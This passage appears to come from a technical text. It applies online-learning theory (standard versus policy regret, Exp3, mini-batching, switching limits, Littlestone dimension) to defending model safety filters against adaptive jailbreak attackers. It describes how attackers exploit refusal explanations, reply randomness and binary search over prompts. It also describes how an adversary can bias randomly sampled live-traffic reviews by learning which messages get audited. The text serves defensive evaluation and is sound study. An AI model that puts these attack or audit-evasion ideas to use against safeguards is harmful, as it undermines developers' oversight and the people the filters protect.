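A static suite supplies only one loss table. With ten versions and 100 attacks, there are $2^{1000}$ possible tables of zeros and ones, or about $10^{301}$. A developer who always runs the version with the fewest failures might have no regret on the recorded suite and still lose every round on an adversary's list, although that list is also fixed in advance. Passing a suite therefore does not establish robustness even to oblivious adversaries.

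One exercise in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* is to consider whether experiments can measure the quality of an algorithm for adversarial settings. The hint is to distinguish experiments that could show the algorithm is good from those that could show it is bad. A single list of attacks on which the algorithm does badly shows a weakness. To show that no such list exists, testers would have to try every list or prove a theorem. Random sampling does not rule one out, because the worst list may be extremely rare in the population sampled.

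### Low regret with a high loss

Regret is the difference between Hedge's loss and the best single filter's loss, so it can be small when both losses are large. If the best of the ten filters lets through 4,000 of the 10,000 attacks, Hedge is guaranteed to let through at most about 4,107 on average. At that limit, regret is about 1% of the attacks, and about 41% of the attacks succeed. A developer with only one filter always has zero regret, however bad the filter is, because the filter is compared only with itself.

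The guarantee becomes useful for security when at least one version is good. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* gives a bound for Hedge that depends on the best action's loss. If the developer knows beforehand that the best version will fail at most $U$ times, a suitable learning rate keeps the regret below $2\sqrt{2U\ln K}$. With $U = 100$, the bound is about 43, so the total loss is at most 143.

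Filters can sometimes do better because they make yes-or-no predictions. Suppose the developer runs all ten filters on every prompt, learns afterwards whether the prompt was an attack, and follows the majority of the filters that have made no mistake so far. Each mistake by this procedure eliminates at least half of the remaining filters. If one filter never makes a mistake, the procedure therefore makes at most $\log_2 10$ mistakes, which means no more than three. Once every filter has made a mistake, the procedure has no filters left to follow, and *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* notes that this usually happens quite soon.

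In each case, the developer needs to know how well the best version will do on the attacks that arrive. A suite measures how well that version did on old attacks, and the regret bound does not let the developer infer future performance from that result.

### Why the bounds survive an attacker who reacts

The bounds for Hedge and Exp3 also hold against adaptive adversaries under the standard definition of regret. Adaptive attackers are stronger, but the proof assumes very little about the attacker.

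In round 37 of an attack on Exp3, the attacker has seen which versions ran in the first 36 rounds and uses that to write the next prompt. The attacker may know the probabilities of the developer's next draw but not its outcome. Because the prompt is written before the draw, each version's loss on it is a fixed number given the history up to then, and Exp3's estimate of that loss is still correct on average. The inequality for the total weight is arithmetic and holds for any sequence of non-negative losses. Adding up the rounds gives the same bound as before.

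The version with the lowest total loss may now depend on the developer's random draws, because the attacker reacts to them. Exp3's bound compares the learner with the version that has the lowest loss on average over those draws. To bound regret against the version that does best in each run, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi use a modified algorithm, Exp3.P, which keeps every version's probability above a minimum. Their bound on its expected regret is about 2,680 in the example, or 0.27 per attack.

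### Standard regret and policy regret

The harder question is what the comparison means once the attacker reacts. If $f_t$ is the loss function in round $t$ and $X_1,\dots,X_t$ are the learner's actions, standard regret is

$$\max_{y}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},X_t) - f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)\right].$$

The second term is the loss of the comparison action $y$. This action replaces the learner's action in the current round, but the adversary still reacts to the learner's actions in all earlier rounds. An oblivious adversary ignores those actions, so the term is exactly what $y$ would have lost. Nobody could have suffered that loss against an adaptive adversary, because the attacker would have to respond to the versions that the learner chose while the developer secretly ran $y$ every time. Arora and colleagues call this "not a feasible situation" and see no reason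 to use it as a baseline.

They propose policy regret instead:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right] - \min_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

Now the comparison action faces the losses that it would have provoked itself. The two definitions agree when the adversary is oblivious.

Two filters are enough to separate them. Filter A explains why it has blocked a prompt, while filter B gives a bare refusal. Filter A is also slightly better at stopping any given attack. The attacker uses the explanation from one round to improve the attack in the next. Suppose that the probabilities of a harmful output are these:

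| Situation | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A ran in the previous round | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Filter B ran in the previous round, or this is the first round | 0 | 0.1 |

A defender who runs the same filter for 10,000 rounds then gets the following results.

| Filter in every round | Expected loss | Standard regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,999 | 0 | 7,999 |
| B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

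Always running A gives zero standard regret because B would have done even worse on the attacks that A's explanations made possible. But a defender who had run B from the start would never have faced those attacks and would have lost 1,000 instead of 8,999, a difference that policy regret counts.

A guarantee of low standard regret makes a learner favour A, the worse filter. Whatever happened earlier, A's loss on the current attack is 0.1 lower than B's, so every round with B adds 0.1 to the regret against A. Exp3's regret bound for two filters is about 312, so on average it can run B in at most about 3,115 rounds and must run A in at least the other 6,885. Its expected loss is at least 6,500, more than six times the loss from always running B, even though the guarantee holds.

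Arora and colleagues describe an extreme version of this effect. An algorithm could look for an action that always makes every action in the next round incur a loss of 1, and then repeat it. Its own loss would be as high as possible, but its regret would stay small because every competitor would incur the same loss. Arora and colleagues say that such an algorithm has only learned "how to make its competitors look bad". *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) proves that in some settings, any sequence of play that does well on either standard regret or policy regret must do badly on the other.

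Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues warn that the older results on adaptive adversaries are easy to misread. Exp3's bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ does not contradict the proof that an adaptive adversary can force regret to grow in proportion to $T$, because the bound is on standard regret and the proof is about policy regret. A guarantee of low regret against "adaptive" attackers may therefore be much weaker than a security team would expect.

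*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* considers standard regret meaningful when the learner's actions have little effect on the total loss of the best action. A small company's filter might meet this condition if its attackers send the same prompts to thousands of targets and ignore the replies. Standard regret is also closely linked to equilibrium in game theory, where each player considers whether changing strategy would help if the opponent did not react. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* finds that standard regret and policy regret need not conflict when the opponent is a self-interested agent who also uses a suitable learning algorithm, but a real attacker may not use one.

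Later work applies policy regret to games in which the situation changes from one move to the next. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) considers an opponent who always responds in the most damaging way to the learner's current strategy. Policy regret then compares the learner with the strategy that does best once the opponent has responded to it, which is close to what a developer choosing a defence wants to know. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) likewise calls policy regret the natural benchmark for adaptive opponents.

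Even policy regret may compare the learner with too narrow a set of competitors. Arora and colleagues focus on competitors that repeat a single action. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) argues that this is a restrictive standard in a repeated game and proposes a measure whose comparison strategy can change over time and respond to what has happened. For example, a developer might do better by rotating filters than by using any one filter permanently.

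### The parallel with replay

Replaying recorded attacks on a new model resembles the comparison in standard regret. Arora and colleagues do not discuss attack suites, so the parallel is an analogy and not one of their results. Suppose that an attacker spent $T$ rounds on an old model $o$, and that testers now send the same attacks to a new model $n$. The replay measures

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(o,\dots,o,n),$$

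while an attacker who had worked on the new model from the start would have caused a loss of

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(n,\dots,n).$$

The replay tests the new model on attacks made in response to the old one. Similarly, standard regret evaluates the comparison action on losses that the adversary chose in response to the learner.

The two filters show that replaying old attacks can give a success rate higher or lower than a live attacker's. If A is the old filter and B the new one, nearly every replayed attack succeeds against B. The developer might reject B as worse than A, although a live attacker would succeed against B only 10% of the time. If B is the old filter and A the new one, no replayed attack succeeds against A, but a live attacker would succeed about 90% of the time from the second round onwards. These numbers are invented, and only experiments can show how much the two rates differ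 for real systems.

The analogy between regret and a suite's score is imperfect. Regret counts every round of one contest, whereas suites often combine attacks on several old models and leave out attacks that failed. The definition of regret doesn't account for how that selection affects the score. A replay also has no learner, so the $\sqrt{T}$ bounds don't limit the difference between a replayed score and a live one.

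The analogy fits conversations poorly if each turn counts as a round. Standard regret would keep the old model's replies in the history and change only the current one. In a replay, the new model writes all the replies, so the result corresponds to neither of the two sums.

The most useful difference is that testers, unlike players in the online learning game, can sometimes run the attack again. *Online Learning with Composite Loss Functions* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2014) defines "counterfactual feedback", in which the player learns what the loss would have been after every possible history of actions. With two filters, there are 1,024 such histories by the tenth round, and a recorded attack follows only one of them. A tester with an automated attack can restart it on the new model and observe the history in which that model ran from the beginning. This is harder with human attackers,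 who will remember what they learned from the old model.

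## Lower bounds once the attacker reacts

Exp3 keeps standard regret low even when the attacker reacts to the defence. No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret, which compares how well the defender does with how well a fixed defence would have done against the attacks it would have provoked. Arora and colleagues prove this with an adversary who reacts only to the defender's first move.

### An attacker who never forgets the first round

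Suppose a developer has two filters and faces 1,000 attacks. Whatever algorithm the developer uses, there is one filter that it starts with at least half of the time. Call that filter $y$ and its probability $p$. The adversary knows the algorithm and sets the losses as

$$f_1 = 0, \qquad f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_1 = y \\ 0 & \text{if } x_1 \neq y \end{cases} \quad\text{for } t \ge 2.$$

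If $y$ runs in round 1, all 999 remaining attacks succeed, regardless of which filter runs later. If the other filter runs in round 1, no attack succeeds. The developer's expected loss is $p(T-1)$, which is at least 499.5. Running the other filter in every round would have resulted in zero loss, so the policy regret is also at least 499.5 and grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

The standard regret is zero, because under any given history both filters have the same loss.

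The adversary can do more damage when there are more versions. It can pick the version the algorithm is least likely to start with, which the algorithm chooses first with probability at most $1/K$, and punish every other start. The policy regret is then at least $(1-1/K)(T-1)$, or about 899 for ten versions and 1,000 attacks.

No feedback helps the developer, because nothing they do after round 1 changes any loss. A real example might be a filter whose first reply reveals a rulebook that all the versions share. Few leaks would do so much damage, and a real developer could write new rules, whereas the player in the theorem has only the versions it started with. The theorem rules out a guarantee against every reacting attacker, but it does not rule out guarantees against attackers with particular limits.

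An adversary can also exploit a specific algorithm, such as Exp3. Exp3 calculates its probabilities from the losses it has incurred, so an adversary can repeat the calculation and set each version's loss equal to its current probability. Any version that becomes more likely to run then incurs a larger loss, and Arora and colleagues state that the probabilities converge to equal shares. With ten versions, the loss is then 0.1 per round, or roughly 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. A developer who always ran the same version would do far better, because the adversary's copy of Exp3 would lower that version's probability after each loss, and the loss would shrink with it.

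*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) treats the linear lower bound as a known impossibility and lists ways around it. Some theorists limit the adversary's memory. Others study smoothed adversaries, which must draw their moves from spread-out distributions and so cannot aim precisely at one weak point. The paper lets the adversary remember everything but caps the total effect of history on the losses at order $\sqrt{T}$. The adversary in the proof would exceed that cap, because changing the first move changes 999 losses.

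### Rates for attackers with limited memory

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues rank adversaries by how much of the defender's past can affect a loss. The table gives the lowest policy regret a defender can guarantee against each, omitting constants, the number of versions and logarithmic factors.

| Adversary | What the loss in a round depends on | Full-information feedback | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
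| Oblivious | The current version | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Oblivious with switching costs | The current version, plus a charge of 1 for each change of version | $\sqrt{T}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Memory of one round | The current and previous versions, in any way | Between $\sqrt{T}$ and $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Memory of $m \ge 2$ rounds | The current version and the $m$ before it | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
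| Unrestricted | Every version so far | $T$ | $T$ |

The attacker who learned from filter A's explanations in the earlier example has a memory of one round. An attacker who keeps notes on every attempt has unrestricted memory. Switching costs apply when a developer faces a fixed list of attacks but incurs a penalty for every change of filter, perhaps in engineering time or in failures during the changeover.

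Over a million rounds, the three rates are 1,000, 10,000 and 1,000,000. To halve the regret per round, a defender needs four times as many rounds at the $\sqrt{T}$ rate and eight times as many at the $T^{2/3}$ rate. At the linear rate, playing more rounds does not reduce the regret per round.

Attackers with equally long memories can force different rates. In *Online Learning with Composite Loss Functions*, Dekel and colleagues study losses that combine the values of the player's last few actions. If the loss is a known weighted average of those values, the rate under bandit feedback is still $\sqrt{T}$. If it is the larger of the last two values, so that one bad choice can raise the loss in two rounds, the rate is $T^{2/3}$. They also note that counterfactual feedback, which shows the loss for every possible history, brings the rate back to $\sqrt{T}$ against any adversary with bounded memory.

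### The random-walk argument

The $T^{2/3}$ lower bound comes from an adversary who makes the developer incur a large loss to compare filters. There are two filters, each switch between them adds 1 to the developer's loss, and the developer sees only the loss of the filter that is running. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues let the loss of filter 1 follow a random walk, which moves up or down each round by a random amount of typical size 1. The loss of filter 2 is the same walk shifted by a constant $T^{-1/3}$, and a coin toss before the game decides whether the shift is up or down.

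A developer who stays with one filter sees only a random walk, which looks the same whether that filter is the better or the worse one. Changing filters gives some evidence, because the loss then moves by the gap as well as by the random step. For a million rounds the gap is 0.01, so the evidence from each change is very weak. The developer needs about $1/0.01^2 = 10{,}000$ changes to tell which filter is better, and these add 10,000 to the total loss. A developer who makes far fewer changes is close to guessing, and can expect to lose an extra 0.01 in about half of the rounds, or 5,000 in total. Both amounts are of order $T^{2/3}$.

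The developer could find a gap of 0.1 with about 100 changes. With a gap of 0.001, the developer could pick a filter at random and lose at most 1,000. The adversary does best with a gap in between, where the developer loses about as much by finding the better filter as by ignoring the difference. Under full-information feedback, the developer sees both losses at once and can see the gap in a single round, so this adversary is harmless.

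Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that some fixed sequence of losses forces an expected regret of at least $T^{2/3}/40$ over $T$ rounds. Their proof uses losses that follow a random walk, so they had to let losses drift outside any fixed interval. Over a million rounds, such a walk typically moves about 1,000 from its starting point, whereas a harmful output is a loss of 1. They left the problem with bounded losses open.

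Dekel, Ding and colleagues solved this problem later that year in *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013). Smaller steps alone would keep an ordinary random walk within bounds, but they would also expose the gap. Independent noise in each round would stay within bounds too, but the developer could then run each filter for a long stretch and compare the averages, switching only once. Their "multi-scale" random walk avoids both problems. Each round's value is the value from an earlier round plus fresh noise. The earlier round's number is the current round's number in binary with its last 1 changed to a 0. For example, round 180 (10110100) builds on round 176 (10110000).

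Over a million rounds, no value in this walk is the sum of more than 20 noise terms, so the losses can stay between 0 and 1. Each change of filter also gives the developer at most 20 useful comparisons, so finding the better filter still takes many changes. The resulting lower bound for $K$ versions is

$$\frac{K^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}}{100\log_2 T}.$$

The theorem also applies when each attack simply succeeds or fails, because the adversary can replace each version's loss with a biased coin toss that gives 1 with probability equal to the original loss and 0 otherwise. The theorem establishes how fast regret grows, but its constant is too small to be useful in practice. With ten versions and a million rounds, the guaranteed regret is only about 11.

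A defence can learn faster by changing version frequently, so keeping regret low can require many changes. Dekel and colleagues show that for any algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ before switching costs, such as Exp3, some sequence of losses makes it change versions in a number of rounds almost proportional to $T$.

### When testing every version is not enough

Replaying each incoming attack on every version may reveal little about an attacker who remembers two rounds. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues construct an adversary who gives every version the same loss in the current round, namely

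$$f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t) = \ell_{t-1}(x_{t-1}) + \mathbb{1}[x_{t-1} \neq x_{t-2}],$$

where $\ell_{t-1}$ is the loss from the random-walk construction and the second term is 1 if the version changed in the previous round and 0 otherwise. The developer pays one round late for choices made in the switching-cost game.

Replaying the current attack on both filters gives the same result for each. The developer learns the loss from the previous choice but not the loss the other choice would have caused, as with bandit feedback. The regret is again of order $T^{2/3}$. The proof shows that a developer can test every version on every attack and still lack the information needed to choose between versions. This adversary is a worst case, however, and replays would be informative against many real attackers.

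### Mini-batching

Arora and colleagues also give a defence that achieves the $T^{2/3}$ rate against an attacker who remembers only the last $m$ rounds. The developer divides the $T$ rounds into blocks of length $\tau$. At the start of each block, Exp3 picks a version, which runs for the whole block. At the end, the developer gives Exp3 the average loss over the block, and Exp3 updates its weights as if a single round had passed.

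After the first $m$ rounds of a block, the attacker remembers only the version now running, so the losses are exactly what that version would have suffered if it had run from the beginning. Earlier blocks therefore affect at most $m$ rounds of each block, and Exp3 learns mostly from losses that each version caused itself.

If $R(J)$ is the algorithm's bound on standard regret over $J$ rounds, its policy regret with blocks is at most

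$$\tau R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

The first term is the usual regret, scaled up because each of Exp3's decisions now lasts $\tau$ rounds. The second covers the rounds in which the attacker still remembers another version, and the third covers an incomplete block at the end. Longer blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. Using Exp3's bound $R(J) = \sqrt{7JK\ln K}$ and a block length of $\tau = (7K\ln K)^{-1/3}\,T^{1/3}$, Arora and colleagues obtain

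$$(m+1)(7K\ln K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

plus terms that grow more slowly. With ten versions, $(7K\ln K)^{1/3}$ is about 5.44. For an attacker who remembers one round, the figures are as follows.

| Attacks | Block length | Leading term of the policy-regret bound | Per attack | Exp3's standard-regret bound per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,088 | 1.09 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 5,052 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
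| 1,000,000 | 18 | 108,843 | 0.11 | 0.013 |

With 1,000 attacks, the bound guarantees nothing. With 10,000, the defender could still let through about 5,000 more attacks than the best single version would have. The guarantee becomes useful only over very long runs.

The bound also requires blocks longer than the attacker's memory, so no block length works against an attacker who never forgets. Even with a million attacks, the blocks last only 18 rounds, which is too short against an attacker who remembers 20. A developer who knows $m$ can lengthen the blocks in proportion to $m^{2/3}$, and the leading term of the general bound becomes $2(7mK\ln K)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$. With $m = 20$ and a million attacks, the blocks last about 135 rounds and the bound is 0.30 per attack. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for MTS with Bandit Access to Multiple Predictors* (Coşa and Eliáš, 2025) reaches the same dependence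 on $m$ with an algorithm that mostly runs its current choice and occasionally interrupts it to test another.

Mini-batching still works when the player learns of losses late. Wan, Sun and Zhang (2022), in *Bounded Memory Adversarial Bandits with Composite Anonymous Delayed Feedback*, study a player who sees only a running total of recent losses, some from earlier rounds. If the attacker's memory is bounded, mini-batching keeps policy regret at order $T^{2/3}$. Standard regret can still grow linearly in $T$, even if the attacker has a memory of only one round.

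Their proof uses two versions, one of them secretly better. In odd rounds the better version loses 0 and the other loses 1, but the player does not see this loss until the next round. In even rounds both versions lose 1 if the player used the better one in the previous round, and 0 otherwise. The player therefore observes 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, whatever it does, and cannot learn which version is better. Over 1,000 rounds its expected standard regret is at least 250. But the player loses 500 in total however it plays, even if it uses the same version throughout, so its policy regret is zero. The theorem about the first round gave the opposite result, with zero standard regret and high policy regret.

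Bounding the adversary's memory does not always make the problem learnable. In games where the situation changes from one move to the next, *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* finds that the player would need impractically many rounds to achieve low policy regret, even against some adversaries with no memory. The adversary must also be stationary, meaning that it always responds to the same strategies in the same way. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* likewise assumes a fixed response rule, so that the adversary's behaviour settles once the player has kept to one strategy for $m$ episodes. An attacker who picks up a new technique halfway through a campaign would violate this assumption.

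### A limited number of updates

Most developers cannot change their defence after every attack. Altschuler and Talwar (2018), in *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching*, give the player a budget of $S$ changes over $T$ rounds. They prove that, with two versions and full-information feedback, a reacting adversary can force a standard regret of at least

$$\frac{T-1}{2} - S.$$

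The adversary makes no attack in round 1. In each later round, it sends an attack that defeats the version the developer used in the previous round but not the other version. After round 1, the developer therefore loses every round in which it keeps the same version. Since it changes versions at most $S$ times, its total loss is at least $T-1-S$. Exactly one of the two versions would have lost in each round after the first, so their total losses add up to $T-1$, and the better version loses at most $(T-1)/2$. The developer's loss therefore exceeds the better version's by at least $(T-1)/2 - S$.

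With 1,000 attacks and ten updates, at least 989 attacks succeed and the standard regret is at least 489.5. The regret bound falls to zero only when the developer can make about 500 updates, or one for every two attacks.

Standard regret is a questionable measure here. A developer who had actually run one version throughout would have lost all 999 rounds after the first, because the attacker would have aimed at that version every time. The policy regret is therefore zero or negative. The total loss of at least $T-1-S$ is more informative for a security team because it does not depend on any comparison.

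Against oblivious attackers, a small budget of changes helps much more. Altschuler and Talwar show that with full-information feedback, the best achievable regret is of order $T\ln K/S$ while $S$ is below about $\sqrt{T\ln K}$, and of order $\sqrt{T\ln K}$ above that. With bandit feedback, it is of order $T\sqrt{K}/\sqrt{S}$ throughout. The table applies these rates to two versions and a million attacks. The oblivious columns ignore constants and logarithmic factors, so they show only how the regret scales.

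| Updates allowed | Reacting attacker, lower bound | Oblivious attacker, full information | Oblivious attacker, bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 499,990 | 69,315 | 447,214 |
| 100 | 499,900 | 6,931 | 141,421 |
| 1,000 | 499,000 | 833 | 44,721 |
| 10,000 | 490,000 | 833 | 14,142 |
| 100,000 | 400,000 | 833 | 4,472 |

When the attack list is fixed, a developer who can replay every attack on both versions gains nothing in this scaling from more than about 830 updates. Against the reacting attacker, 10,000 updates reduce the bound by only 2%.

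The changes that $S$ counts can differ from real defence updates. In the theorem, a change is a move between two existing versions, including a return to the old one. A real update may produce a version that resists attacks on both of its predecessors, which the theorem does not allow for. Before the next round, the attacker must also see which version ran last and have an attack ready that defeats it. If a developer updates a filter monthly, attackers have plenty of time to do this, but they may not find such an attack.

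### A target that does not learn

A deployed model that never changes has $S = 0$. In the limited-switching theorem, it would lose every round after the first, but only because the construction gives the adversary an attack that works against it. Security testers want to find out whether such an attack exists.

An elementary calculation shows when reacting helps against a target of this sort. Let each attack be a single message $x$, chosen from a finite set, and let $s(x)$ be the probability that it produces a harmful output. The calculation rests on four assumptions:

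1. The target stays the same throughout.
2. Every attack opens a fresh session, and random variation in one session is independent of the others.
3. The attacker knows $s(x)$ for every available attack.
4. The attacker wants either as many successes as possible or at least one.

Let $s^*$ be the highest value of $s(x)$. Whatever happened in earlier sessions, the next attack succeeds with probability at most $s^*$. Over $n$ sessions, a reacting attacker can therefore expect at most $n s^*$ successes, and the chance that every attack fails is at least $(1-s^*)^n$. Sending the best message $n$ times reaches both limits, and this is a fixed list, so reacting gives the attacker no advantage. If the rules forbid repeats, a fixed list of the $n$ messages with the highest success probabilities still does as well as any reacting attacker.

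The fourth assumption matters because an attacker with a different goal can benefit from reacting even against a known target. Suppose an attacker has three attempts and wants to achieve two different harmful outcomes, each with a 50% chance per attempt. The best fixed plan makes two attempts at one outcome and one at the other, and achieves 1.25 outcomes on average. An attacker who tries for the first outcome until it succeeds, then switches to the second, achieves 1.375.

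Dropping the third assumption makes a much larger difference. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 messages works, each equally likely, and that every refusal reveals whether the right message is earlier or later in the list. An attacker who halves the range each time needs at most 11 attempts, while a fixed list of 11 messages has a 1.1% chance of including the right one. Reacting helps here only because the refusals reveal something about the target. An attacker who already knew the target would need a list of only one message.

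If every refusal were identical, the reacting attacker would lose this advantage too. The attacker would see only that refusal until the first success, so it could list all its attempts in advance. Reacting across sessions therefore helps an attacker who wants one success only to the extent that failed attempts differ in what they reveal. Real replies do differ, and Jain and colleagues found that attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, compared with none of 36 without that history.

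For a target that meets the first two assumptions, the weakness of a static suite is therefore its choice of attacks. Some fixed list of attacks would be as strong as any adaptive attacker trying to maximize successes, but writing that list would require knowing the target very well.

The second assumption fails if the target remembers earlier sessions, or if a monitor suspends accounts after several suspicious requests. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues kept the attacker's instructions the same and varied the defending model's memory. Attackers succeeded in 31 of 54 contests when the defender started fresh each time and in 17 of 54 when it could see the previous rounds. A result from fresh sessions may therefore not apply to a product that keeps a history.

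Within a conversation, reacting to replies can help even an attacker who knows the target perfectly. Suppose the model answers an opening message with a story half of the time and a list the other half. One follow-up works only after a story, and another only after a list. An attacker who reads the reply always succeeds, while a fixed script contains only one follow-up and succeeds half of the time. If an attack needs five such choices in a row, the attacker who reads the replies still always succeeds, but a fixed script succeeds about 3% of the time.

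The advantage comes from randomness in the replies. If the model always gave the same reply to the same messages, an attacker who knew the model could predict the whole conversation and write a script that did just as well. With random replies, the attacker needs a rule that chooses each message after seeing the last reply. The earlier calculation then applies to whole conversations, with such rules in place of single messages. An attacker who knows the best rule gains nothing by changing it between sessions. Testers could fix such a rule in advance by writing it as a program.

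## Sampling guarantees when attackers or developers react

The confidence limit for a clean run assumes that testers draw attacks at random and that nobody reacts to the draw. Live monitoring can break the second assumption. If a developer reviews a random share of incoming messages, attackers may notice which ones get reviewed and change what they send next. A stored suite avoids this problem, but the developer may keep changing the defence in response to scores on the suite.

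### Auditing live traffic

Suppose a developer reviews each incoming message with 5% probability. An attacker may be able to tell which messages the developer reviewed, perhaps because a review leads to a warning. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) models this as a game. In each round, the adversary submits an item, the sampler decides at random whether to keep it, and the adversary sees the decision before choosing the next item. The adversary knows the sampling method and the current sample, but not future draws.

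Later traffic can depend on the sample even when no one is hostile. Woodruff and Zhou (2026) note in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* that interactive systems create such dependence naturally. For example, if reviewers sometimes block messages, ordinary users who reword a blocked message also create this dependence.

To define a representative sample, let $\mathcal{R}$ be the collection of categories that the reviewers care about, where each category $R$ is a set of possible messages. A sample $S$ represents the traffic $X$ to within $\varepsilon$ if

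$$\left|\frac{|S\cap R|}{|S|}-\frac{|X\cap R|}{|X|}\right|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } R \text{ in } \mathcal{R}.$$

If attempted fraud makes up 12% of the traffic and $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, attempted fraud must make up between 7% and 17% of the sample. The same margin must hold for all the other categories at once.

### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

The sample size needed depends on how finely the categories can divide the messages. When the traffic is fixed in advance, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this. It is the size of the largest set of messages that the categories can split in every possible way.

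Suppose each message has a severity score and each category contains the messages with severity at most some threshold $b$. These categories have VC dimension 1, because any single message is inside some categories and outside others, but given two messages of different severity, no category contains the more severe one and leaves out the less severe one.

The Littlestone dimension is the corresponding measure when the adversary reacts. Suppose a learner has to guess whether each message belongs to some unknown category. The adversary shows a message, hears the guess, declares it wrong and picks the next message. The Littlestone dimension is the number of consecutive mistakes the adversary can always force while at least one category still fits all the declared answers. *Robust Streaming, Sampling, and a Perspective on Online Learning* (Dogariu and Yu, 2023) defines it as the depth of the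 largest complete tree of messages, branching at each answer, in which every path matches some category. The Littlestone dimension is never smaller than the VC dimension.

With 1,024 severity levels, the Littlestone dimension is 10. The adversary starts in the middle of the scale, and each answer halves the range in which $b$ can lie. If severity can be any number between 0 and 1, the adversary can keep halving the range forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite, although the VC dimension is still 1.

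The ten filters from the earlier example also form a collection of categories if each filter stands for the set of prompts it blocks. The collection's Littlestone dimension is at most 3, because a complete tree of depth 4 would need 16 different filters. This matches the three-mistake limit for following the majority of the filters that have made no mistake.

### An attack on random sampling

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev describe an attack for the severity scale from 0 to 1. At each step, the adversary sends a message with a severity in the middle of its current range. It moves to the upper half of that range if the developer reviews the message and to the lower half otherwise. Five steps might go as follows.

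| Step | Current range | Severity of the message | Reviewed? | Next range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | No | 0 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | Yes | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.375 | No | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.3125 | Yes | 0.3125 to 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.3125 to 0.375 | 0.34375 | No | 0.3125 to 0.34375 |

The developer has reviewed the two mildest of the five messages, with severities 0.25 and 0.3125. The reviewed messages are always the mildest, whatever the random draws, because each new message is more severe than every reviewed one and milder than every unreviewed one. After 1,000 messages, the developer will have reviewed only the mildest 50 or so. The category of messages no more severe than the most severe reviewed one contains the whole sample but only about 5% of the traffic.

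The severity categories have a VC dimension of only 1, so a modest sample would represent all of them well if the traffic were fixed. The attack therefore does not depend on small samples in the usual sense.

The attack depends on an extremely fine severity scale, because halving the range 1,000 times takes 1,000 binary digits. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev also give a version that shrinks the range more slowly. It sends messages from near the top of the range, so the usual outcome, no review, shrinks the range only slightly. With a 5% review rate, the range would still shrink by a factor of about $10^{86}$ over 1,000 messages, which requires more levels than any real severity scale has. After the first few dozen messages, the severities would also be almost identical, so the reviewers' estimate of the median severity would be close to the true value even though its rank in the traffic was badly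 wrong. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev describe the attack as "theoretical only".

### How large a sample is enough

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that a larger sample repairs the problem when the number of categories is finite. Their result covers reservoir sampling, which keeps a sample of fixed size $k$. The first $k$ messages enter the sample, and each later message $i$ enters with probability $k/i$ and replaces a randomly chosen member. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final sample represents the traffic to within $\varepsilon$ if

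$$k\ge\frac{2\,\bigl(\ln|\mathcal{R}|+\ln(2/\delta)\bigr)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of categories. The table uses a margin of five percentage points and 95% confidence.

| Categories chosen in advance | Reviews needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,952 |
| 11 | 4,870 |
| 1,000 | 8,478 |
| 1,000,000 | 14,004 |

The proof begins with a single category. The adversary must choose each message before the random draw, so the sample's estimate matches the truth on average. Exp3's loss estimates stayed correct against adaptive attackers for the same reason. To cover many categories, the proof divides the permitted failure probability $\delta$ equally among them, which adds the term $\ln|\mathcal{R}|$.

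A developer who wants to know only one rate, such as the share of messages that draw a harmful answer, therefore needs no larger a sample to handle adaptivity, apart from constant factors, provided the definition of harm is fixed before the audit and the reviewers apply it correctly. The attack on the severity scale does not contradict this, because it misrepresents a category whose boundary depends on the draws and so could not have been named beforehand. Reviewers who had decided in advance to count messages with a severity above 0.7 would have got nearly the right answer.

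These guarantees apply to the sample as it stands when the traffic ends. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev show that a slightly larger reservoir keeps the sample representative at every point, as a developer who watches the rates continuously needs.

### The link between sampling and regret

The number of categories can overstate the difficulty. Suppose the developer wants to find which exact messages make up a large share of the traffic. There is one category for every possible message, so $\ln|\mathcal{R}|$ may be huge or infinite. But the Littlestone dimension is only 1, because each category contains only one message.

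Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification*, prove that the Littlestone dimension $d$ is the right measure. Against an adaptive adversary, a sample of order

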